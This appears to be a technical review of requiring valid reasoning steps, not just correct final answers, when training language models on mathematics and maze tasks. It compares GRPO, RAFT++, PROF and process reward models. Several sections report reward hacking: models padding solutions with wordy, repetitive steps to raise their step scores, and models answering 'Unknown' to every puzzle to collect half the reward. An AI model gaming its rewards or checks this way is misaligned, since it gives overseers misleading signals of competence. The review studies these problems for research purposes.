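# Requiring both a correct answer and valid reasoning steps when training language models

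## Right answers with wrong steps, and how training treats them

Language models usually write out their working before stating an answer to a mathematics problem or science question. In training, developers sample many solutions from the model, compare each final answer with a known correct one, and train the model to produce more of the solutions whose answers match. This training usually doesn't check the working, so a solution that reaches the right answer by a bad argument is rewarded as much as a correct derivation.

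Several research groups have tried requiring both a right answer and valid steps. Some delete right-answer solutions with bad steps from the training data. Others reduce the reward for those solutions, or score the steps once the answer has been found correct. Supporters expect this to produce more accurate models whose steps people can rely on. Sceptics reply that training on answers alone already raises accuracy a great deal, and that the programs and models that check the steps also make mistakes.

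### Traces, steps and flawed positives

A *trace* is the written working before the final answer. How a trace is divided into *steps* is partly convention. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for example, starts a new step at every line break. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a *flawed positive* as a trace whose final answer matches the reference answer but which has at least one logically invalid step. A *sound trace* has the right answer and no invalid steps. Many papers call flawed positives "false positives" or "spurious successes".

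One of Ding and colleagues' examples comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. The problem is from AIME 2024, an American competition. Alice picks a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite nonempty set whose largest element lies in A. Bob's list has 2024 sets, and the solver must find the sum of A's elements. Exactly 2^(a−1) sets have a as their largest element, so the task is to write 2024 as a sum of distinct powers of two. That gives A = {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, whose sum is 55. The model wrongly subtracted one from each count, tried sets of the form {1, 2, …, n} and found that none fit. It settled on n = 10 anyway and added the numbers from 1 to 10, which also gives 55.

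The definition of a flawed positive also covers much milder cases. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes two solutions to a problem in which a round of two reflections and a shift is applied to a point six times, and the solver must find the starting point from the end point. Two rounds return any point to its original position, so the starting point and end point are the same. One solution mistook single operations for whole rounds and undid two rounds instead of six, which gave the right point only because two is also even. The other worked out that positions repeat every two rounds and answered correctly, but then got one coordinate wrong while double-checking. Both count as flawed positives, though only the first used a wrong method.

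Researchers disagree about whether to call this text "reasoning". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the tokens a model emits before its answer need not lead logically to that answer, however much they resemble human scratch work. Their objection concerns what we can infer about the model from a trace. A reader can still judge whether a step is valid from the text alone.

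A procedure that makes this judgement is a *step check*. It can be a trained model, a language model acting as judge, an ordinary program or a proof checker. *Answer-only selection* does without one and keeps or rewards every trace whose final answer is right. A *step filter* removes traces from the training data when they fail the step check. A *hard gate* is a reward rule that gives a flawed positive the same reward as a wrong answer. The three rules part ways in only one of the four possible cases:

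| | Every step valid | At least one invalid step |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Sound trace. Answer-only selection, the step filter and the hard gate all reward it. | Flawed positive. Answer-only selection rewards it, the step filter removes it, and the hard gate treats it as a wrong answer. |
| **Answer wrong** | Rare. None of the three rewards it. | Ordinary failure. None of the three rewards it. |

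The lower left cell is nearly empty because valid steps, carried through to the end, give the right answer. It mostly contains unfinished work and correct answers that the answer checker failed to recognise. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audits these checker errors, which penalise the model for correct work.

### Two ways of training on right answers

In rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning, developers sample traces from a model, discard those with wrong answers and continue ordinary training on the rest. The method goes back to *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), which prompts a model with a few worked examples to write a rationale and an answer for each of many problems. Rationales that end in the right answer go into the training set. For problems the model got wrong, the procedure supplies the right answer and prompts for a rationale that leads to it. Fine-tuning on both sets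 improves the model, and the cycle repeats. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) formalises the method with a filter that checks only whether the model's answer equals the reference answer, and an objective that maximises the probability of the remaining rationales and answers given their questions. Discarded traces are not used in training, so the model does not learn to avoid them.

*STaR* notes in its conclusion that the method collects many poor rationales when chance performance is high, as with yes-or-no questions, and leaves open how to filter them out. A step filter is one way to do this, but it lowers the *yield*, the share of sampled traces that pass selection and can serve as training data.

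Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses the wrong answers as well. *Where the Verifier Fails* describes it as the dominant recipe for training mathematical reasoning after the initial pretraining. For each question the model generates a group of traces, which in this setting go by the name *rollouts*. A checker gives each one a reward that depends only on the final answer, typically 1 for right and 0 or −1 for wrong, as *F-GRPO* (2026) sets it out. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, then compares each rollout with the others for the same question. Earlier methods trained a separate network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward as that baseline. For a group of G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of rollout i is

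$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with negative advantage. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities.

Suppose five of eight rollouts reach the right answer and earn a reward of +1, while the other three earn −1. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The right rollouts are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 1.25 below, so the variance is (5 × 0.5625 + 3 × 1.5625)/8 = 0.9375 and the standard deviation is about 0.97. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about +0.77 for each right rollout and −1.29 for each wrong one. The advantage applies to every token in the rollout, so an invalid step in a rollout with a right answer is reinforced with the same weight as the valid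 steps around it.

Now suppose that two of the five right rollouts are flawed positives and that a step check catches both. The same formula gives:

| Rule | Each sound trace | Each flawed positive | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only selection | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Step filter (drop the two, then compute) | +1.00 | no update | −1.00 |
| Hard gate | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

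The filter keeps the flawed argument out of training, while the gate trains the model against it. Ye and colleagues refine the filter by using a model that scores steps to choose which right-answer rollouts enter the update. Ding and colleagues refine the gate by subtracting an adjustable amount from a flawed positive's reward.

The size of the push also depends on how the rest of the group did. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, there is nothing to compare, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong rollout. If one rollout is right and seven are wrong, the right one gets +2.65. If seven are right and one is wrong, each right one gets only +0.38. A lucky answer to a hard question therefore moves the model about seven times as much as a lucky answer to an easy one. Ding and colleagues sorted questions by the share of rollouts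 that got them right, and found that flawed positives were also most common where that share was low. They don't see this as entirely bad, because a flawed positive may be the only starting point a model has on a question it cannot yet solve.

### How a wrong argument arrives at a right answer

Mang and colleagues sorted flawed positives into six types. They took 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks and collected four solutions to each from Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained with answer-only reinforcement learning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the categories, and four PhD students then judged the solutions and revised the categories.

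| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | A few tested cases stand in for a proof | Tests n = 1, 2, 3 and declares n² + n even for all n | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | The error does not touch the final answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | A transformation goes ahead with no check that it is allowed | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0; x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
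| Unverified assumptions | An unproved assumption happens to hold | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, as the one with the largest area in fact is | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method gives the right number | Reduces 16/64 by striking out the two 6s | 22 |
| Miracle steps | The correct expression appears with no derivation | After confused working, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 |

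Striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid because it also turns 26/63 into 2/3. A checker that compares only final answers marks the 1/4 as correct, and training then makes the model more likely to strike out digits.

Some types matter much more than others. Dividing by x without excluding zero omits a line that a strict marker would want, but the method is otherwise sound. Mild flaws like this, together with outcome irrelevance, account for 49 of the 131 labels. Numerical coincidence and miracle steps, where little or nothing connects the working to the answer, account for 43. One trace can receive several labels, so these are not counts of traces. In one of Mang and colleagues' examples, the model fails twice to find a pair of functions satisfying an equation, writes down the correct pair without deriving it, checks it only for n = 1, and then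 makes a calculation error that doesn't affect the answer.

### How common they are at the start

Mang and colleagues' counts describe a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Two other studies measured flaws before reinforcement learning, both using a language model as the judge. Ye and colleagues took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Claude, Anthropic's model, found flaws in 26.28% of the correct responses. Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to judge Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B, and found flaws in 20% to 40% of the correct responses. Of these three models, only Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a raw pretrained model. The other two had been through their developers' own later training, so for them "before reinforcement learning" means before the training that the study considers.

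Roughly a quarter to a third of small mathematics models' solutions with correct answers seem to contain wrong steps, though the figure depends on how strict the judge is. Ding and colleagues found that weaker judges flagged harmless things, such as an unsimplified fraction.

Larger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed traces, and gave them to leading models of September 2025. Human annotators found flaws in the traces for 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These are not general rates, because the questions were chosen to elicit flawed reasoning. Annotators also sometimes struggled to assess o4-mini's traces because they were so terse.

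### When rewarding them does harm

Ye and colleagues put the worry into a formula. Let α be the chance that the model produces a trace with valid reasoning, and suppose that such a trace always earns the reward of 1. Let ε be the chance that a trace with invalid reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. Valid traces contribute α to the expected reward, and invalid ones, which make up the remaining 1 − α, contribute ε(1 − α):

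$$E[r] = \alpha + \varepsilon(1-\alpha) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha + \varepsilon$$

They conclude that the second term biases training, because a model can collect more reward without reasoning any better. This follows from the formula only if the model can raise ε, that is, get better at reaching right answers by invalid means. If ε stays fixed at, say, 0.14, expected reward rises by 0.86 for every unit of α, and the model still does best by reasoning validly every time. In that case, flawed positives weaken the training signal but don't change its direction.

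Improving the guesses by a small gain in ε raises expected reward by 1 − α times that gain. At α = 0.3, this is 0.70 per unit, close to the 0.86 per unit from improving the reasoning. At α = 0.9, it is 0.10. The incentive to improve the guesses is strongest in weak models and on hard questions.

Part of ε comes from the question format. Guessing at random gets about half of yes-or-no questions right. *ContextRL* (2026) shows a model picking the correct option in a multiple-choice question about magnets after misreading two facing south poles as attracting each other. Ding and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers alone. Its reasoning was flawed in 45.7% of its right answers on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with 15.5% on AIME 2024, where the answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

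A model's guess at an AIME answer is better informed than a random one, which would almost never be correct. When Mang and colleagues made their model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for between 33% and 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had produced miracle steps, against 63% for the other types of flawed positive. They suspect that the model memorised answers in pretraining, but concede that the link is only a correlation. If they are right, training could plausibly strengthen one component of ε.

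Work on faulty answer checkers supports the same conclusion. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) observes that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the damage from rewarding the wrong behaviour depended mainly on how common that behaviour was at the start and how well it agreed with the true reward. One checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer began with fewer errors than a symmetric checker but still produced a worse model. Some evidence from programming, where a "false positive" is a program that earns reward by passing faulty tests, supports the opposite conclusion. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) confirmed that 47.57% of 2,821 such rewarded cases were wrong code, but attributes the collected reward to selection rather than learning.

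For mathematics, the published figures allow a rough test of whether ε rises under answer-only training. Dividing the share of all traces that are flawed positives by the share with invalid reasoning gives ε. Before training, Ye and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.4% accuracy on five benchmarks, and 26.28% of its right answers were flawed, which puts ε at about 7%. After ordinary GRPO, it averaged 49.9%, with 8% of right answers flawed, and ε was still about 7%. On these numbers, the model learned to reason validly more often, while its invalid reasoning was no more likely to reach a right answer.

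Ding and colleagues' run suggests the opposite. They trained the same model on answers alone and found that the flawed share of right answers stayed near 30% while accuracy rose. If accuracy went from 20% to 60%, ε would have had to rise from 7% to 31%. Both calculations are uncertain. Ye and colleagues' two audits may not have covered comparable questions, and a judge that wrongly flags a steady share of sound traces would keep the flawed share in Ding and colleagues' run flat even if the model's reasoning had improved.

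## The case for selecting by the answer alone

Developers who reward only the final answer can accept that some right answers come from bad arguments. They claim that a program can check an answer with little compute and almost no error, and that judging the reasoning as well has more drawbacks than benefits.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one of the best-known successes of this approach. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model using GRPO, without first showing it any worked solutions. Programs set the reward by comparing the final answer with the reference answer or by running the model's code against test cases. The model also earned reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags, but the reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was valid. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

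Each of those steps used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, so the run produced about 5.3 million traces. DeepSeek capped their length at 32,768 tokens and later at 65,536. An answer check uses only the end of a trace, while a language model checking the steps would have to process all of each trace it judged.

### Why DeepSeek avoided process reward models

A *process reward model* is trained to score each step of a trace. For its reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used neither process reward models nor models that score whole answers, because it had found that both are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. In reward hacking, the model in training finds outputs that the reward model scores highly but that aren't good. Developers can retrain the reward model to keep up, but this takes a lot of computation and complicates training.

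DeepSeek also tried process reward models early on and gave up on them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. DeepSeek also said that process rewards from a model inevitably lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek gave these reasons for a design choice but didn't back them with a measured comparison of step checks and answer checks. The reward hacking it documents involved a different kind of reward model, trained to predict which reply people prefer. DeepSeek used that model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

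The objection is also weaker against schemes that require both a right answer and valid steps. If a step score can earn reward by itself, a model that fools the scorer is rewarded even when its answer is wrong. When both are required, a wrong answer earns nothing, however good its steps look. If a model learned to fool the step check completely, selection would again depend on the answer alone, and the developers would have wasted the resources spent on the check and any sound traces it had wrongly rejected.

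Answer checks that compare two numbers are hard to game because the comparison doesn't depend on how persuasive the solution sounds. But *Where the Verifier Fails* found answer checkers that rejected correct work, and a model can guess the right answer when there are few possible answers.

### Keeping more traces, including unusual ones

A step check reduces the yield most on hard questions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 10% of its attempts. In eight attempts, it has a 57% chance of getting at least one right answer. If 40% of the right answers are flawed positives, the top of the range that Ding and colleagues found before reinforcement learning, even a perfect step check would accept only 6% of attempts, and the chance of at least one success would fall to 39%. Nearly a third of the hard questions that would have given the model a success to train on would then give it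 none.

Answer-only selection also leaves the model free to find its own methods. DeepSeek hypothesized that reasoning patterns defined by people might limit what the model explores. During training, R1-Zero began to check its work, go back and try other approaches, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. A strict step check could discourage this behavior. A trace in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it still contains an invalid step, so it is a flawed positive under a literal reading of the definition. Designers of a step check must decide whether abandoned attempts count, a decision that an answer check doesn't require.

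DeepSeek's results give some support to the worry about human patterns. An intermediate model trained on thousands of examples of conversational, human-style reasoning scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, against 77.9% for R1-Zero. After more training, the finished DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples, so the drop may be weak evidence that human-style steps are bad for a model.

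### Training on right answers and nothing else

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much a model improves when it trains only on its own solutions that reached the right answer. They started from RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a form of rejection sampling that draws four solutions to each problem and repeats the sampling and training with the updated model.

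RAFT++ improves on RAFT with two corrections from reinforcement learning. The model changes as it trains on a batch, so the solutions in the batch become less typical of what it would now write. RAFT++ therefore weights each token by the model's current probability for it divided by the probability when the model wrote it. It also clips this ratio in the same way as GRPO.

Xiong and colleagues trained two small models on about 860,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three mathematics benchmarks. PPO is the older method that GRPO simplifies.

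| Method | Learns from | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Right answers | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Right answers | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | Right and wrong answers | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Right and wrong answers | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. A model that trains only on its successes soon settles on a few ways of writing solutions and stops finding new ones. Raising the limit on the probability ratio kept entropy higher in the Llama model and improved its later results.

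RAFT++ trains only on responses with correct answers, so flawed positives make up a larger share of its training data than of GRPO's. If they seriously reduced accuracy, a comparison of the two methods should show it. But Xiong and colleagues didn't check the reasoning steps, and both methods selected by the answer alone, so their comparison doesn't show how much either would have gained from removing flawed positives. Ye and colleagues later added their step filter to RAFT++.

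Plain reinforcement learning, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, scored 24.2% on the Llama model, against 27.6% for RAFT++. One explanation Xiong and colleagues suggest is that labelling a whole solution bad because its final answer is wrong may be too coarse. That would be a reason to check more than the answer. They also found that plain reinforcement learning improved most when they dropped the questions on which every rollout was wrong. GRPO already ignores those questions. A hard gate combined with the plain +1 and −1 rewards would create more such questions, and could harm training as well as waste data.

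### Solving mazes with traces from other mazes

RAFT++ trains on traces that are mostly sound. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on traces unrelated to the problem.

Their task was to find a path from a start to a goal in a maze of 30 by 30 cells. They generated the traces with A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and for each one it adds the distance travelled to reach it to an estimate of the distance remaining. It repeatedly moves the cell with the lowest total to a closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, until it reaches the goal. The trace records each of these operations, with the cell's coordinates and costs.

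This format lets a program check the steps exactly, whereas most studies of mathematics rely on language-model judges. Valmeekam and colleagues' program replays the trace and marks it invalid at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the open list. A trace also fails if its operations don't produce the final path it gives.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from random weights on 500,000 mazes. The models used the design of a small Qwen model, but with a vocabulary of 944 tokens. Some were trained only on mazes and correct paths, and others also on the correct A\* traces. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the traces between mazes, so each example had a well-formed trace of a search through some other maze, followed by the correct path for its own maze.

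The experiment used two kinds of training maze. Mazes made with Wilson's algorithm have no loops, while mazes with randomly placed walls can have them. The test sets held 1,000 mazes from each of five generators. The table gives the percentage of correct paths.

| Test mazes | Loop-free training: no trace | Loop-free training: correct traces | Loop-free training: swapped traces | Random-wall training: correct traces | Random-wall training: swapped traces |
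|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (loop-free) | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Kruskal (loop-free) | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Depth-first (loop-free) | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's walk (caves) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

Models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and often much better, even though none of the traces they wrote were valid. They typically wrote a search through a different maze and then gave the right path for the one they had been asked about. The random-wall result held when the researchers changed the model's starting weights and when they shuffled the traces differently. They conclude that a developer who wants accuracy doesn't need to make traces meaningful.

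### Where irrelevant traces stopped helping

Every trace in the swapped data was irrelevant, whereas answer-only selection produces a mixture of mostly sound traces and some flawed positives. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried mixtures, using 50,000 loop-free mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped a small share of the traces and recovered only when they swapped most of them. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. Real training data resembles the mixtures with a small share of swapped traces, which lowered accuracy. However, a flawed positive is usually much closer to a valid solution than a trace from the wrong maze is.

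Reinforcement learning then reversed the order, and the model with the lowest share of valid traces solved the most mazes. After GRPO with rewards for correct paths, the models that had started with 25%, 50% and 75% swapped traces solved 82.5%, 87.9% and 91.2% of Wilson mazes, respectively. Of their correct paths, 91.9%, 73.6% and 13.2% had a valid trace.

The results look different for a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A\* traces written out in English. These are again percentages of correct paths:

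| Test mazes | Before fine-tuning | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Kruskal | 1.5 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Depth-first | 1.3 | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Drunkard's walk | 14.5 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Random walls | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues see this as largely consistent with their main result, because swapped traces raised accuracy far above that of the model before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning with no traces did the same, and did better than swapped traces on four of the five test sets. Correct traces did better than swapped ones on all five. On depth-first mazes, correct traces raised accuracy by about 21 points compared with no traces, while swapped traces lowered it slightly. So in the one pretrained model they tested, the content of the traces did matter.

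Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B may have scored nearly perfectly without traces because it had already seen maze problems and only needed to learn the answer format. In their companion work, pretrained models that learned from question-answering traces gave results like those of the small maze models. In mathematics, by contrast, *EntroCoT*, a method for filtering fine-tuning data, reports gains from removing traces whose steps are wrong.

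### What answer-only rewards did to valid traces

Valmeekam and colleagues also measured how often correct paths had valid traces in models that learned from correct traces. For the loop-free model on familiar mazes, 97.7% of correct paths had a valid trace. For the random-wall model, the share was between 81% and 93%, depending on the test set. It fell to 51.8% in a separate test on problems longer than those the model had trained on.

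They argue that validity is not a reliable predictor of correctness, since a reliable one would give 100%. That standard is very strict. Combining their accuracy figures with their error counts shows that, before reinforcement learning, responses with invalid traces still reached a correct path in about 3% to 5% of cases for the loop-free model and 10% for the random-wall model. An invalid trace was therefore a strong sign of a wrong answer.

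This percentage is ε in Ye and colleagues' formula. The mathematics figures don't show clearly whether ε rises under answer-only training, but the same calculation can be done on the maze data, where the steps can be checked exactly. The figures below pool all five test sets before and after GRPO, which rewarded correct paths and ignored the traces.

| Model | Correct path | Correct path and valid trace | Correct path when the trace is invalid (ε) |
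|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, before GRPO | 43% | 41% | 3–5% |
| Loop-free, after GRPO | 49% | 47% | 3% |
| Random-wall, before GRPO | 45% | 39% | 10% |
| Random-wall, after GRPO | 68% | 32% | 53% |

In the loop-free model, accuracy rose because the model wrote valid traces more often. Rewarding answers alone made the random-wall model much better at finding paths, but ε rose fivefold and the share of responses with both a correct path and a valid trace fell.

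Some of the new errors may be minor. The share of the random-wall model's traces that failed because they closed a cell not on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. A model could make this error by leaving out the line that opens the cell, while still searching sensibly. The models were also small and trained only on mazes. Still, the experiment that best supports answer-only selection on accuracy also shows that it can make reasoning less valid.

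### Step rewards that taught nothing

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried many ways of rewarding reasoning steps and found none that worked. This supports the case for checking only the answer.

They built two sets of puzzles. In GraphLA, the model must work out the price of a dish from a chain of statements such as "4 crab cakes cost 68 dollars more than 3 spaghetti carbonaras". In GraphLI, it must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules. About half of the problems in each set have a missing or altered link, which makes the right answer "Unknown" in GraphLA and "No" in GraphLI.

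Liu and colleagues divided the traces into steps by sentence, by line break or by explicit tags. They tried three sources for the step rewards: a language-model judge, a rule that compared intermediate values with the true ones, and measures based on entropy. In some versions, the answer tokens received only the answer reward and the reasoning tokens only the step reward. In others, the reasoning tokens received a weighted mix of the two. None of these gave a useful learning signal on either set of puzzles for any of the three models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 3 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues add that any plausible step reward was specific to one kind of puzzle. They give no figures for these attempts.

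This supports DeepSeek's complaint that good step rewards are hard to design. It doesn't show that answer rewards are better, because GRPO with answer rewards failed as well. On GraphLA, all three models ended up answering "Unknown" to everything. This scored exactly 50%, so they got half of the reward without reasoning, even though the answer check worked perfectly. On GraphLI, where guessing would give about 50%, GRPO reached 50.3%, 61.0% and 78.3%.

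Answer rewards worked for some models when training began with easier problems. Training on small GraphLA puzzles before the full-sized ones took two of the three models to 94.1% and 97.1%, though the smallest stayed at 50%. Liu and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, adds a correct worked solution to each group of rollouts, so that every group contains at least one success. It reached 65.7%, 60.6% and 99.3% on GraphLA without the easier puzzles. So valid steps were useful to these models as examples, even though nobody found a way to turn them into a reward.

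Liu and colleagues also don't report testing a hard gate, which withholds the answer reward when a correct answer comes with flawed steps. They rewarded steps separately or combined the step and answer rewards. A gate might have helped with the puzzles where the models answered "Unknown" for no reason. It could have done little for the solvable puzzles in GraphLA, since the untrained models got fewer than 1% of those right.

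### When people read the trace

The evidence for answer-only selection comes from two different settings. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters and solves competition mathematics, but DeepSeek reports gains in correct answers, which don't show how many of the traces were sound. In the maze and puzzle experiments, a program can check the steps, but the models are small and the tasks are artificial. Neither setting shows that a large model's accuracy would stay the same or improve if its developers removed flawed positives.

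If people use only the answer, a flawed trace does little harm. But many people also read the trace, which DeepSeek-R1 displays in full. DeepSeek's R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a trace, so the company added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained DeepSeek-R1, even though this slightly reduced performance. The reward makes a trace easier to follow but doesn't make its argument more valid, and a fluent bad argument may be more convincing than a garbled one.

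Kambhampati and colleagues cite this effort as an example of the problem with treating traces as thoughts. They also distinguish the raw trace from an explanation written afterwards for a reader. DeepSeek's training makes a similar distinction by applying its helpfulness reward only to the final summary. Valmeekam and colleagues recommend that an independent party verify the solution in safety-critical uses, and that nobody rely on the trace.

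This works well for a maze, a program with good tests or the root of an equation, where a reader can confirm the answer without knowing how the model found it. It doesn't help with a legal argument or a diagnosis, where there may be no quick check and the reader mainly has to judge the reasoning. Answer-only training is also hardest to use on these tasks. DeepSeek says its method depends on a reliable reward, and that extending it to tasks without one, such as writing, remains an open problem.

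## Filtering training examples by answer and steps

Ye and colleagues' Process Consistency Filter (PROF) filters rollouts by their steps during reinforcement learning. It uses step scores only to select which rollouts the model trains on, and rewards those rollouts based on the final answer alone.

### Choosing four rollouts out of eight

For ordinary GRPO, Ye and colleagues sampled four rollouts per question and trained on all four. For PROF they sampled eight and trained on four, which they chose like this:

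1. An answer checker gives each rollout +1 or −1.
2. A process reward model scores every step, and each rollout gets the average of its step scores. A rollout with a single step, or with 30 or more, loses 10 points, which sends it to the bottom of the ranking.
3. The rollouts split into a right group and a wrong group.
4. PROF sets how many to keep from each group, as close to two and two as the numbers allow.
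5. From the right group it keeps the rollouts with the highest scores. From the wrong group, a variant called PROF-POS keeps rollouts at random, while PROF-BOTH keeps those with the lowest-scored steps.

Suppose five of eight rollouts are right, with average step scores of 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.72 and 0.58, and the three wrong ones score 0.80, 0.55 and 0.40. PROF chooses the split that maximizes the number of right rollouts times the number of wrong ones, because that gives GRPO the most contrast to learn from. When it keeps four rollouts, two of each gives 4, while three and one gives 3. It therefore keeps the right rollouts at 0.94 and 0.91. PROF-BOTH also keeps the wrong ones at 0.55 and 0.40, and drops the one at 0.80 because its steps look sound despite the wrong answer. With two of each, the right rollouts get an advantage of +1.00 and the wrong ones −1.00. The right rollout at 0.85 is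 left out of training, even though it may be perfectly sound.

PROF's printed algorithm multiplies a wrong rollout's score by −1 and then keeps the lowest results. This would select the wrong answers with the best steps, the reverse of what the text describes, so anyone reimplementing PROF from the algorithm may want to check that line.

The split depends on how many rollouts were right:

| Right rollouts out of eight | Right ones kept | Wrong ones kept | Right ones dropped |
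|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | none |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

PROF keeps the best correct answers available without requiring a minimum score, so if there are only one or two, it keeps them whatever their steps look like. This preserves training examples for hard questions, where a filter with a minimum score would often discard the only correct answer. But PROF filters only on questions that the model already answers correctly at least three times in eight, so it does nothing about flawed positives on the hardest questions, where Ding and colleagues found them most common.

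### Accuracy against GRPO and against blended rewards

Ye and colleagues trained three models on about 860,000 mathematics problems. They compared PROF with GRPO and Blend, a common alternative that adds the average step score, weighted by 0.8, to the answer reward. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
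|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.5 | 23.4 | 11.6 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 49.9 | 23.6 |
| Blend | 35.3 | 47.3 | 15.7 |
| PROF-POS | 40.2 | 50.6 | 25.4 |
| PROF-BOTH | 39.6 | 51.7 | 22.7 |

The better PROF variant beat GRPO by 3.0 points on the smallest model and by 1.8 on the other two. But which variant did better depended on the model, and on Llama PROF-BOTH scored 0.9 points below GRPO. Ye and colleagues used a process reward model trained on text from Qwen models, and they suggest that PROF-POS works better when the scores are less reliable because it doesn't use those scores on wrong answers. That explanation is reasonable, but a developer starting with a new model wouldn't know in advance which variant to use.

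The 50.6 average for PROF-POS on the 7B model may be a copying error. The scores printed for PROF-POS average 50.4, while 50.6 is also the average for a version of PROF in the same paper that skips the balancing of right and wrong answers. The two rows match on four of the five benchmarks and differ by exactly one point on the fifth. The 51.7 for PROF-BOTH doesn't have this problem, but a good part of its gain comes from AMC 2023, a small competition set where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. Accuracy fell from 20.6% to 17.5% on AIME 2024. PROF-BOTH gained between 1.5 and 2.3 points on the three larger benchmarks, which is more reliable evidence of improvement.

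Blend did worse than GRPO on all three models, though it used the same process reward model that helped PROF. During training with Blend, outputs kept getting longer and entropy fell quickly towards zero. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write many wordy, repetitive steps, which raised its average step score without helping it solve problems. This is the reward hacking that DeepSeek warned about. Using the scores to choose rollouts seems to reduce this reward hacking, because padding a solution with high-scoring steps gets it into the training batch but doesn't increase its reward.

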